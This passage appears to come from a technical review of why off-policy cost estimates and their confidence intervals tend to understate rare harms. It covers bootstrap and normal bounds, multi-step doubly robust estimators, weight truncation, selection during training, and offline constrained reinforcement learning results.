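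Analysts usually add a confidence interval to an estimate, but two common methods for computing one give little warning in the most dangerous case. The survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists both the normal approximation, which computes a standard error from the log, and the bootstrap, which resamples the log.

For the log with two harmless risky actions, the estimated standard error is about 0.0011. A normal 95 percent upper bound is therefore

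0.0018 + 1.64 × 0.0011 ≈ 0.0037

which is still well below the limit. Across all logs of this size, the estimate's actual standard deviation is about 0.031, or 27 times the standard error that the analyst calculates.

The error bar is too small because it is computed from the same log as the estimate, and that log contains no harmful instance. If one of the two risky actions had caused harm, the standard error would have been about 0.05 and the upper bound about 0.13. The error bar is wide only when the log contains a harmful instance, and in that case the estimate is already above the limit.

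A sample that misses the largest values has a low mean, so a lower bound on expected reward calculated from it is usually still true. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) tested lower bounds on the mean of a distribution with a long upper tail, using samples of 20 to 2,000 values. Student's t-test, which uses the normal approximation, was too cautious in small samples, with an error rate below the permitted 5 percent. An upper bound on expected cost fails in exactly the samples that miss the largest values, because their low mean makes the bound too low.

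A safety log can also be much more skewed than the distribution in their test. Skewness, a standard measure of asymmetry, is zero for a normal distribution, about 1.4 for that test distribution, and about 70 for the weighted cost of a single logged decision in the running example.

Normal intervals can fail even without weights. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the normal interval has zero width if a language model gets every test question right or every one wrong. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than they should, while two simple alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one, performed well.

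In the running example, the other actions cause a few harmful events, so the analyst gets a small but plausible standard error rather than a zero-width interval, which would look suspicious.

In *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015), Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance is unreliable in general. Suppose an analyst stops collecting data once the estimated variance falls below a chosen tolerance. They show that there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, by which the analyst will probably have stopped, even if the problem needs far more data. Their upper bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. But they also give a practical example with up to a million samples, in which the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small and gave a false impression of accuracy.

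They suggest a different check that uses only the weights. It measures the heaviest record's share of the total weight, averaged over many simulated logs, and they give 0.01 as a possible threshold. In the running example, this share is about 0.04 with 2,000 decisions, so the check correctly flags the log as too small. With 15,000 decisions the share is about 0.007 and the log passes, but about a fifth of the estimates are still under the safety limit, as shown below. The check doesn't use the costs, so it can't account for how rarely the risky action causes harm.

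### Why resampling cannot supply the missing harm

To bootstrap an estimate from 2,000 decisions, the analyst draws 2,000 records at random from the log, returning each one before drawing the next. Some records appear several times and others not at all. The analyst recalculates the estimate from this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

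If the log has no harmful instance of the risky action, no resample can have one either. In the log with two harmless instances, about 95 percent of the resampled estimates are below 0.0037, which gives nearly the same bound as the normal approximation. More resamples would measure the spread within this log more precisely, but they would add no information about harm missing from the log.

A more sophisticated version, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, adjusts for skew. It kept the error rate close to 5 percent at every sample size that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh tested. But it estimates the skew from the sample, and almost none of the relevant skew appears in a log with no harmful instance of the risky action.

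*Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) studies when the bootstrap works for direct estimates. Its guarantee requires a minimum logging probability for everything the new policy might do, and it holds only as the log grows without limit. With finite data, the bootstrap's intervals are generally too narrow, and with a single record the interval is a single point. In a simple navigation task, the intervals contained the true value much too rarely when the log had fewer than 50 episodes.

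Their remedy for small logs is to add copies of each record with the reward moved slightly up or down. In the navigation task, this brought the intervals' reliability close to the intended level. It would do little for the running example, where the noise level they recommend would raise the upper bound on the doubly robust estimate only from 0.0037 to about 0.0040, because small changes to harmless costs don't resemble a rare cost of 1.

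They also use regularisation where the log has few relevant records, and prove that the bootstrap then gives valid intervals in large samples. However, these intervals are for the regularised estimate, which may differ from the policy's true value. If regularisation has pulled the risky action's predicted cost toward that of common actions, such an interval can lie entirely below the true cost.

Bootstrap intervals are much more reliable when overlap is good. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* compared them with exact answers in tests with bounded weights. Across three groups of settings, the intervals contained the true value 93 to 97 percent of the time for weighted estimates, 92 to 96 percent for doubly robust estimates and 87 to 91 percent for direct estimates. The figure for weighted estimates fell to 89 percent in a setting with poor overlap. *Kernel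 weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) found that the reliability of the intervals closely followed the accuracy of the estimates, because the estimates' bias carried over to the intervals.

### Bootstrapping a learned model

A model of the environment can make bootstrap intervals much narrower, but it can also centre them on the wrong value. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) studied this trade-off for lower bounds on reward. Its first method resamples whole episodes, fits a new model to each resample, and simulates the new policy in that model. The lower bound is the 5th percentile of the results from 2,000 resamples. The second method bootstraps a doubly robust estimate with normalised weights, using one model fitted to the full log.

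They tested both on the hill-climbing car problem and on CliffWorld, where a moving point has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They found the true value of each policy from a million simulated runs, and repeated the hill-climbing test 400 times and the CliffWorld test 100 times. In CliffWorld they used one model with the right form and another without the linear terms it needed.

Both methods generally gave tighter bounds from less data than methods that used weights alone. Their error rates were close to or below the permitted 5 percent, although they could exceed it with only two episodes. The misspecified CliffWorld model converged to a bound that was too low, which was a safe error because it made the policy look worse than it was.

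Hanna and colleagues warn that an error in the other direction would make the method unsafe. They distinguish two sources of model bias, missing data and misspecification. When the log lacks data on an action, the result depends on what the analyst assumes about it, and a cautious assumption can keep the bound safe. In the hill task, for example, they assumed that an untried action left the car where it was. They consider misspecification more serious because its error persists as the log grows.

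The low error rates in CliffWorld are weak evidence that a cost model that underpredicts is safe, because the misspecified model there happened to be pessimistic. The logging policy was also a noisier version of the new one, so the log probably contained plenty of falls. A safety log from a careful policy would contain few failures.

In the running example, the earlier model that predicts the log's average cost for every action is too optimistic about the new policy. If the analyst bootstraps this model, the 95 percent upper bound on the policy's cost is about 0.0039 with 2,000 decisions and 0.0023 with a million. The true cost is 0.0218, so the extra data makes the analyst more confident in a wrong estimate.

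Hanna and colleagues derive a bound on the model's bias, but the bound depends on the largest possible reward and is too loose to use as a correction. They recommend measuring the model's error on held-out data with importance weights to estimate how well the model will predict for the new policy. In the running example, this check has the same weakness as the estimate, because the weighted error will be small if the held-out data contain no harmful instance of the risky action.

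They prefer the doubly robust version when the model's quality is unknown, because its estimate converges to the right value as the log grows. With little data, however, the normalised weights pull the estimate toward the logging policy's value. This is dangerous for a safety check, because a safe logging policy makes its more harmful replacement look safe too.

### What a log without harm can rule out

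Medical researchers often have to interpret a trial in which nobody suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long, rather than conclude that the treatment is harmless.

If n independent trials produce no harm, the exact 95 percent upper limit on the probability of harm is the value p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution as

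p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, which medical researchers call the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators use this rule for side effects that did not occur in clinical trials, although it can overestimate their frequency.

The difficulty is deciding which trials to count. An analyst who counted all 2,000 logged decisions would get 3/2,000 = 0.0015, but that figure limits how often the logging policy causes harm through the risky action. For the risky action itself, the log has only two trials. The upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78, so the new policy's cost could be as high as

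0.0018 + 0.1 × 0.78 ≈ 0.08

or eight times the limit. The normal approximation gave 0.0037 for the same log.

The new policy satisfies the limit only if the risky action's cost is at most 0.082. An analyst who sees only harmless instances would need 36 of them to establish this, which would take about 36,000 logged decisions. If the action's true cost is 0.20, the chance that all 36 are harmless is about one in 3,000. This calculation assumes the analyst already knows which action to examine. A log with thousands of rare actions may have only one or two records of each.

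### How much data would be enough

To have a 95 percent chance of logging at least one harmful instance of the risky action, the operator needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000 decisions

This is still too few for a reliable estimate. A log of that size contains three harmful instances on average, but about 15 percent of such logs contain exactly one. That one instance adds only about 100/15,000 = 0.0067 to the estimate, which comes to roughly 0.0086, below the limit. The table shows approximate results for the doubly robust estimate and its normal 95 percent upper bound:

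| Logged decisions | Estimate below the limit | Upper bound below the limit | Upper bound below the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 15,000 | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| 30,000 | 6% | 0.2% | 15% |

A valid 95 percent upper bound falls below the true cost at most 5 percent of the time. With 30,000 decisions, the normal bound still falls below it three times that often. It rarely approves this policy, whose cost is more than twice the limit, but it would more often approve a policy whose cost is just above the limit.

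False passes are more common with 15,000 decisions than with 10,000, because one harmful instance is enough to put the estimate above the limit in the smaller log, while two are needed in the larger one. To reduce the standard deviation to a tenth of the true cost, the operator would need about 410,000 decisions, with around 80 harmful instances of the risky action.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give a general rule for the sample size needed in importance sampling. For a rare event, that size is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy, which measures how much the harmful decisions under the new policy differ from what the logging policy usually produces. With a much smaller sample, the estimate will probably be too low. The rule gives about 3,100 decisions for the running example, but it is accurate only to an order of magnitude. More than half of logs that size contain no harmful instance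 of the risky action.

An operator who also wants to reliably approve safe policies needs more data. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, study how much data it takes to show that a policy exceeds a cost budget in no more than a small fraction of decisions. When costs are 0 or 1, this is the same as a limit on expected cost. For a family of problems in which the logging policy rarely takes the actions of interest, they prove that the data needed grows in proportion to the largest weight. If the safe policy's margin is a fixed fraction of the limit, halving the limit doubles the data needed. When the log is too small, their procedure returns "inconclusive", so a lack of recorded harm doesn't count as evidence of safety.

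## How the error builds up over many decisions

Many policies make a series of decisions, as in a treatment plan, a robot's route or a long conversation, and harm can come long after the decision that made it likely. The doubly robust estimate and the formula for its average error both extend to such episodes. But the weights now multiply from step to step, and the cost model has to predict harm many steps away, so small errors can have large effects.

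### The recursive estimate

Jiang and Li treat each step of an episode as a one-step problem in which the cost of an action includes everything that follows from it. At step t the policy faces situation xₜ, takes action aₜ and incurs cost cₜ. The estimate uses these quantities:

- Q(xₜ,aₜ) is the true expected cost from step t to the end of the episode if the policy takes aₜ now and the new policy makes every later decision.
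- Q̂(xₜ,aₜ) is the cost model's prediction of Q.
- V̂(xₜ) = Σₐ π(a|xₜ) Q̂(xₜ,a) is the predicted future cost before the policy has chosen an action.
- wₜ = π(aₜ|xₜ) / μ(aₜ|xₜ) is the importance weight for that single step.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later costs count for less. At γ = 1 all costs count equally.

The estimate from step t onward is

Dₜ = V̂(xₜ) + wₜ (cₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ,aₜ))

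The analyst sets D to zero after the last step and works backwards. D₁ is the estimate from one episode, and the average of D₁ over the log is the estimated cost of the policy. The expression in brackets is a residual, which is the recorded cost plus the corrected estimate of later costs, minus the prediction. With only one step, the formula is the same as the doubly robust formula used so far.

### The error at each step

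Let w̄ₜ be the weight the analyst uses at step t, and let eₜ be the average of Dₜ minus the true expected future cost, given the situation. After a given action, cₜ + γDₜ₊₁ averages Q plus γ times the average error from the next step. The average of Dₜ is therefore

E_μ[wₜ Q̂] + E_μ[w̄ₜ (Q + γeₜ₊₁ − Q̂)]

The true expected future cost is E_μ[wₜ Q]. Subtracting it gives

eₜ = E_μ[(w̄ₜ − wₜ)(Q − Q̂)] + γE_μ[w̄ₜ eₜ₊₁]

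The term with (w̄ₜ − wₜ) is the one-step error formula, except that the model's error now covers all future cost. The term with eₜ₊₁ is the error from later steps, multiplied by the weight used at step t. A small w̄ₜ reduces the error carried back from later steps, but it doesn't make the estimate safer, because it also leaves more of the model's error at step t uncorrected. That error already includes any later harm the model failed to predict.

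Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, derive the absolute value of this error as a single sum over steps. If kₜ = w̄ₜ/wₜ is the share of the correct weight that the analyst uses at step t, the signed version is

e₁ = −E_π[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ k₁k₂…kₜ₋₁ (1 − kₜ)(Q − Q̂)]

As in the one-step case, the formula covers both misestimated and truncated weights. The shares multiply across steps, so losing a little of the weight at each step can remove most of the correction for a harm that occurs late in the sequence.

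### How a low prediction passes back through time

Suppose a machine can run at full or reduced power at each of 20 steps. If it runs at full power throughout, it has a 0.20 chance of a harmful failure at the end, with a cost of 1. A single step at reduced power prevents the failure. The logging policy chooses full power with probability 0.6 and the new policy with probability 0.9. With γ = 1, the new policy's true cost per episode is

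0.9²⁰ × 0.20 ≈ 0.0243

which is more than twice a limit of 0.01. The logging policy's cost is about 0.000007.

Analysts often train such a cost model with fitted Q-evaluation, which Jiang and Xie (2025) describe in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. For each logged step, the model learns to predict the recorded cost plus its own current prediction for the next situation under the new policy. Each round of training extends the predictions one step further into the future.

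If the model predicts 0.01 for the last step at full power when the true value is 0.20, the error carries over into every earlier prediction. The table covers the case where the machine has run at full power so far and does so again at the step shown.

| Step | True expected future cost | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.200 | 0.0100 |
| 19 | 0.180 | 0.0090 |
| 18 | 0.162 | 0.0081 |
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.00135 |

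All the predictions are too low by a factor of twenty, and the direct estimate is 0.0012, about an eighth of the limit. Yet the model fails to fit its training targets only at the last step. At steps 1 to 19 it fits them exactly, but the targets themselves are too low. An analyst who checked the model against its targets would therefore find an error only at the last step, and only about one logged episode in 16,000 reaches that step without having used reduced power.

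Errors can also accumulate as training carries the cost estimate back from the last step to earlier ones. Suppose the model is exactly right about the last step, but each earlier round of training recovers only 90 percent of the cost it should, perhaps because regularisation pulls estimates for rare cases toward those for common ones. After 19 rounds, 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 13.5 percent of the cost remains and the direct estimate is 0.0033, so the violated constraint again appears satisfied.

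Farajtabar and colleagues fit the model to the recorded later costs instead of to predictions, which removes one source of error. But they have to multiply those costs by importance weights, which brings the large weights into the training.

Fitted Q-evaluation may fail even when the model can represent the true Q. Jiang and Xie explain that the model generally must also be able to represent the targets it is fitted to at each iteration.

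Miyaguchi, in *Asymptotically Exact Error Characterization of Offline Policy Evaluation with Misspecified Linear Models* (2021), derives what remains when a linear model has the wrong form. Under some technical conditions, the error of the direct estimate approaches

−(1/(1 − γ)) × average of R_B × R_χ

as the log grows, where the average is over the logged data. R_B is the immediate cost plus the discounted next prediction, minus the current prediction, so it is positive where the model underpredicts. R_χ is the true ratio of the new policy's visits to the logged visits, minus the closest approximation that the model's inputs can express. The analyst has used no weights at all, yet the error is again a product of a cost error and a weight error. The estimate is too low if the model underpredicts in situations that the new policy visits more often than the inputs can express. The factor outside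 the average is 20 when γ is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99.

### How the weights multiply

In principle, the log can correct the model. An episode at full power throughout has a weight of 1.5 at each step, which gives

1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325

for the whole episode. With that weight, the doubly robust estimate averages 0.0243. If the analyst caps the product at 100, only 3 percent of the correction remains:

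0.0012 + 0.03 × 0.0231 ≈ 0.0019

Here 0.0231 is the cost missing from the direct estimate. The threshold would have to be above about 1,260 for the average estimate to exceed the limit. A cap on each step's weight would have no effect unless it were below 1.5. A cap on the product can be written with the same recursion, and is equivalent to using the correct weight for the first 11 steps, about 1.16 at the twelfth, and 1 after that.

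Even without a cap on the weights, misestimated logging probabilities can cause as much error. If the analyst estimates that the logging policy chooses full power with probability 0.63 instead of 0.60, each step's weight is about 5 percent too small. In a one-step problem, this would leave about 5 percent of the model's error. Over 20 steps it leaves 62 percent, and the estimate averages 0.0099, just under the limit. If the analyst instead estimated 0.57, the average estimate would be about 0.066, so small errors in the weights can also cause a needless rejection.

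The table shows how the loss depends on when the harm occurs, assuming full power at every step until then.

| Step of the harm | Product of weights | Share of correction kept with a cap of 100 | Share kept if the logging probability is 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 | 100% | 78% |
| 10 | 58 | 100% | 61% |
| 15 | 438 | 23% | 48% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3% | 38% |
| 30 | about 192,000 | 0.05% | 23% |

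The estimated cost is therefore especially likely to miss a late harm, for two reasons. The model has to carry the harm's cost back through many predictions, and any of them can lose part of it. The weight needed to correct for this is also largest for late harms, so the analyst is most likely to cap it or get it wrong.

Even with correct weights and a perfect cost model, the doubly robust estimate for the machine is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 8 per episode. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true cost would take about 11 million episodes, compared with 410,000 decisions in the one-step example. Jiang and Li prove that in the hardest case, where an analyst can't treat different histories as the same situation, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than theirs with a perfect model. A better cost model can't remove the noise that comes from the environment.

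The variance grows exponentially with the number of steps. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 and 5.8 billion at 64. Jiang and Xie note that the product of the per-step ratios stays manageable if each ratio is close enough to 1. For instance, a ratio of 1.05 at each of 20 steps gives a product of about 2.7. But that restricts the analyst to new policies that hardly differ from the old one.

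Language models can have very long episodes. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes that the logarithms of the step ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², so the variance of the product of the ratios after t steps is e^(tσ²) − 1. With σ = 0.1, the variance is about 1.7 after 100 steps and 22,000 after 1,000. Taking the t-th root of the product keeps the variance small, but the result is no longer the weight that corrects the estimate. In the machine example, taking the root would turn 3,325 into 1.5.

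A few episodes get large weights, and most of the others get tiny ones. A typical logged episode of the machine has 12 steps at full power and 8 at reduced power, and its weight is about 0.002. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) reports both vanishing estimates and explosive variance in simulated robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps. A vanishing cost estimate would pass any limit. In those tasks, the new policy had supplied 90 percent of the logged actions and random choice the rest, so the new and logging policies were fairly similar at any single step. If each action was an independent draw, the chance that the new policy supplied all the actions in a 1,000-step episode was about 10⁻⁴⁶.

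At long horizons, the numbers may be too large for a computer's ordinary arithmetic. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), values often overflowed to infinity, and substituting other values for the overflowed variances gave misleading results.

With a short log, an estimate from a wrong cost model can be more accurate than a doubly robust estimate that corrects it. In a test where the model was bound to fail, Farajtabar and colleagues found that the direct estimate, which uses only the model, had an error of 0.072 with either 32 or 512 episodes. The standard doubly robust estimate's error fell from 0.185 to 0.048 over the same range, but it took 256 episodes to become more accurate than the direct estimate.

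### Weights on state visits

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) proposes weighting situations instead of whole episodes. Each weight is the product of two ratios, so the length of the episode no longer matters in itself. The first ratio compares how often the new policy and the logging policy visit the situation, and the second is the usual ratio of their probabilities of taking the logged action there.

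The paper illustrates this with positions arranged in a circle. The logging policy usually moves clockwise, and the new policy moves counterclockwise just as often. The product of step ratios has an exponentially large variance, but both policies visit every position equally often. The visit ratio is therefore 1, and the only weight needed is the ratio for a single action.

The method helps when many histories lead to the same situation. If the machine's failure depended only on its last two power settings, the weight on a failure would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. In the original example, only one history leads to the danger, so the visit ratio is 1.5¹⁹ ≈ 2,217, and multiplying by 1.5 for the last action gives the same weight as before, 3,325. In such a case, the large weight reflects a real lack of data.

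The visit ratio also has to be learned, because an operator may know both policies' action probabilities but usually doesn't know how the environment moves from one situation to the next. Liu and colleagues find the ratio by searching for weights that make the flow of visits into and out of each situation consistent with the new policy. Tang, Feng and colleagues caution in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) that the result may be badly biased if the model of the ratio is misspecified.

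Their remedy adds a learned prediction of future reward, which makes the estimate doubly robust again. In large samples its error is the average, over logged situations, of

(true visit ratio − learned visit ratio) × (prediction − value implied by the next step)

In the machine example, the model's predictions are inconsistent with the next step only at step 20. If the learned ratio there is 500 instead of 2,217, 77 percent of the error remains and the estimate is 0.0064. This one wrong weight is enough to make the violated constraint look satisfied, even though the estimate no longer multiplies many weights together.

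DICE methods learn visit ratios while training a policy from logs. A popular shortcut improves the policies, but in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) prove that it removes the visit ratio from the weights, which then correct only for the choice of action in each situation. The table gives the root mean squared errors of their reward estimates, compared with the actual results in three simulated robot tasks.

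| Weights | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action ratio only | 90.62 | 87.58 | 111.63 |
| Visit ratio recovered by Kim and colleagues | 20.70 | 26.44 | 9.20 |
| Visit ratio learned by DualDICE, an earlier method | 58.08 | 162.81 | 20.53 |

Recovering the visit ratio helped greatly, but in HalfCheetah the ratio from DualDICE gave a larger error than using no visit ratio. When Kim and colleagues used the action ratio alone to estimate costs during training, the policies exceeded the cost limit. When they used their own recovered ratio, the average cost was within the limit in all 38 tasks of a safety benchmark.

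All these methods assume that the log describes each situation fully. Suppose the log in the machine example omits how long the machine has run at full power. Every situation at step 20 then looks the same, the visit ratio appears to be 1, and the weighted estimate averages about 0.00001. The product of step weights would still be right on average, because it doesn't depend on telling situations apart. But *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that general methods for incompletely observed situations, including doubly robust ones, usually have variance that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

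Jajoo (2026) proves in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* that the difficulty can come from the data, whatever the estimator. In the paper's example, an agent moves along one of two lanes that look identical, and the lane determines whether the chance of a final reward is one quarter or three quarters. At each step the agent can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a known lane. The new policy always continues, so its chance of reward depends on the lane it started in. The logging policy usually passes through a gate at some point, which erases the information about its starting lane.

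Only episodes without a gate provide information about the new policy, even though the usual measures of overlap look good. Every action always has a probability of at least one sixth, and the log covers both lanes well at every step. To identify the new policy's value correctly 90 percent of the time, the best possible estimator needs 43 logged episodes when they last 4 steps and 143,982 when they last 24. If the operator could run the new policy, seven episodes of any length would be enough.

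## How searching for a good policy selects underestimated costs

The calculations so far concern a single policy chosen without looking at the log. Operators more often compare several policies, or let a training algorithm search a very large number, and keep one whose estimated cost is low enough. A policy can pass this test because its true cost is low or because its estimate is too low. Keeping a policy that passes therefore favours underestimated costs, even if the estimator is right on average for each policy.

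### Choosing among finished candidates

Suppose an operator has three candidate policies like the new policy in the running example. Each relies on a different risky action, which the logging policy takes once in a thousand decisions. Each candidate takes the other two as rarely as the logging policy does. All three have a true cost of about 0.022, so the operator should reject them all.

With a log of 2,000 decisions, each candidate has a 0.67 chance of a false pass. The log may contain harm from one risky action and none from another, so the three results are nearly independent. The chance that at least one candidate passes is

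1 − (1 − 0.67)³ ≈ 0.96

The table shows how this chance grows with the number of candidates, if each relies on a different action.

| Logged decisions | One candidate | Three candidates | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 67% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 15,000 | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 30,000 | 6% | 17% | 47% |

A log that is long enough to test one policy may be much too short to test ten.

If the operator picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages less than 0.004 with 2,000 decisions, although each candidate's own estimate averages about 0.022. In general, for estimates Ĉ₁ to Ĉ_K,

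E[min(Ĉ₁, …, Ĉ_K)] ≤ min(E[Ĉ₁], …, E[Ĉ_K])

because the minimum tends to fall on whichever estimate is too low in that particular log. Jiang and Li's condition for an unbiased estimate, that the policy must not depend on the records in the formula, no longer holds. (Testing the chosen policy on fresh data restores it.)

Operators usually deploy the passing candidate with the highest reward, which is no safer. Suppose a fourth candidate meets the limit and always passes, but earns less reward than the other three, which all exceed the limit. The operator will deploy the fourth only when the other three all fail, which happens about 4 percent of the time.

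The number of candidates matters less than the number of different rare actions they rely on. A hundred versions of a policy that all use the same risky action will mostly pass or fail together, so the chance of a false pass stays near 0.67. But a training algorithm can try every rare action in the log. Suppose a log of 2,000 decisions contains twenty rare actions, each appearing twice and each with a true cost of 0.20. Both instances of an action are harmless with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so about 13 of the twenty look safe.

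The doubly robust estimate can even fall when a policy takes such an action more often. In the earlier log with two harmless instances of the risky action, a policy that takes the action more often gives larger weights to the two negative residuals. The estimate is 0.002 for a policy that never takes the action, 0.0018 for the new policy, and zero for a policy that always takes it, although the true cost of always taking it is 0.20.

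### Why training prefers low predictions

Most training algorithms repeatedly adjust one policy toward actions with a high predicted reward and a low predicted cost, rather than comparing finished policies. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wu, Tang and colleagues explain why this makes the predicted cost too low, using an argument from Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz (1993). If each prediction equals the true cost plus noise that averages zero, the lowest prediction is on average no higher than the lowest true cost, and usually lower.

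Suppose several actions all have a true cost of 0.02, and the noise in each prediction is independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01. With two actions, the lowest prediction averages 0.014. With ten it averages 0.005, which is half the limit in the running example, and with a hundred the average is negative. The effect is smaller when one action has a clearly lower true cost than the rest, because that action then usually has the lowest prediction despite the noise.

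In sequential decisions, the low prediction becomes part of the training target for the previous step, where the algorithm minimises again. If each minimisation lowers the predicted cost by b, the total shortfall over a long episode approaches b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Wu and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so the shortfall can reach up to 100 times b.

Many algorithms don't search for the exact minimum but take a small step toward lower predicted cost. Gao and colleagues argue that the result is similar. Let π̂ be the policy that such a step produces with the predicted costs, and π the policy it would have produced with the true ones. Then

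predicted cost of π̂ ≤ predicted cost of π ≤ true cost of π ≤ true cost of π̂

The first inequality holds because the algorithm chose π̂ to reduce the predicted cost, and the last because π is chosen to reduce the true cost. The middle one is the assumption that the model doesn't overpredict the cost of π. If it does, the overprediction can offset the effect of selection, so a training algorithm won't always end up with an underestimate.

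An algorithm that seeks low predicted cost will also favour the actions that a misspecified model underpredicts, however long the log is.

### How the multiplier responds

Training algorithms often enforce the limit by putting a price on cost. The price is called a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

reward − λ × (estimated cost − d)

It alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, a scheme called primal-dual training. If the estimated cost is above the limit the price rises, and if it is below the limit the price falls, though never below zero:

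new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (estimated cost − d))

In the running example, the new policy's true cost exceeds the limit by 0.0118, so the price should rise. But the direct estimate is 0.0072 below the limit, so the price falls. With a step size of 10, the price would fall from 1 to zero after 14 updates if the estimate stayed the same. The algorithm would then ignore cost until the estimate went above the limit.

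If a policy takes the risky action in a share p of its decisions, the cost model predicts a cost of 0.002 + 0.008p, which stays within the limit of 0.01 even when p is 1. If the action earns more reward than the others, the algorithm can keep raising p past a tenth until the policy always takes the risky action. That policy has a true cost of 0.20, twenty times the limit. With a correct cost model, the limit would have kept the share to about 4 percent.

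A milder error also grows during training. Suppose the model predicts 0.05 for the risky action. When the policy takes that action in a sixth of its decisions, the estimated cost reaches the limit, but the true cost is 0.035. Whenever the Lagrange multiplier converges to a positive value, the estimated cost equals the limit, so the true cost exceeds the limit by the amount of the underestimate. Training tends to use up any margin below the limit that might have absorbed the error.

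Even a tiny error in the estimated cost can matter near the limit. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed estimate, the best Lagrange multiplier is infinite if the estimated cost is above the limit and zero if it is below. If the limit is 0.01, the true cost is 0.0101 and the estimate is 0.0099, the multiplier falls when it should rise.

The cost penalty pushes the algorithm to lower predicted cost only while the penalty's weight is above zero. At zero, the algorithm optimizes reward alone and has no particular tendency to select underpredicted costs. Once the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the weight rises and the selection resumes, so the effect is strongest when reward and safety conflict.

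### Experiments with a fixed log

Offline training uses only a fixed log, so the algorithm never observes what its new policy does. In 2022, Lee and colleagues published an early comparison of a plain cost estimate with an upper bound in this setting. They generated 10,000 small random problems, each with 50 situations, four actions and a cost limit of 0.1. The logging policy had a cost of either 0.09 or 0.11, and the logs contained between 10 and 2,000 episodes.

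One of the tested methods built the model that best fitted the log and solved the constrained problem exactly in that model. With small logs, its policies severely violated the limit in the real problem. This is fairly direct evidence of selection, because the model must underestimate the cost of any policy that meets the limit in the model but violates it in reality. When the log came from the logging policy that met the limit, the method's policies earned no more reward than that logging policy.

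Two other methods penalised policies for departing from the logged behaviour, which reduced violations when the logging policy was safe. When the logging policy itself had a cost of 0.11, staying close to it made the limit harder to meet. In that case, only the full version of COptiDICE generally met the limit. It constrains an upper bound on the cost instead of the plain estimate, and computes the bound by giving more weight to high-cost records until the reweighted log differs from the original by a set amount. With very small logs, using the bound reduced the reward. The bound also worked better than the alternatives when Lee and colleagues varied the limit between 0.08 and 0.12.

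They then compared the two versions of COptiDICE on four simulated control tasks. The limit was 0.1 for the cart with a pole and the walking robot, and 0.3 for the four-legged robot and the humanoid. Four fifths of the logged episodes met the limit, but the version with the plain estimate often violated it. The version with the upper bound did so less. When they repeated the walking task with a log in which only a fifth of the episodes were safe, the plain version violated the limit severely.

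Like the bootstrap, this bound can't account for harm that is missing from the log. COptiDICE has also failed in later tests. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared several offline methods on robots that are rewarded for running but incur cost for exceeding a speed limit. The table gives each policy's cost as a multiple of the cost limit, which was 10 per episode.

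| Robot | Imitating the log | BCQ-Lag | COptiDICE | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4.36 | 8.40 | 11.41 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 19.04 | 63.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 12.14 | 14.92 | 7.84 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 5.38 | 0.07 | 2.34 | 0.30 |

Guo and colleagues argue that minimising over noisy predictions makes the cost estimate too low, and that learning from a fixed log makes the underestimate worse. Their method trains a generative diffusion model to imitate the logged behaviour, then penalises the new policy for departing from it. The method also trains several cost models and adds a multiple of their disagreement to their average prediction. It uses this higher estimate to decide whether to pursue reward, reduce cost or balance the two.

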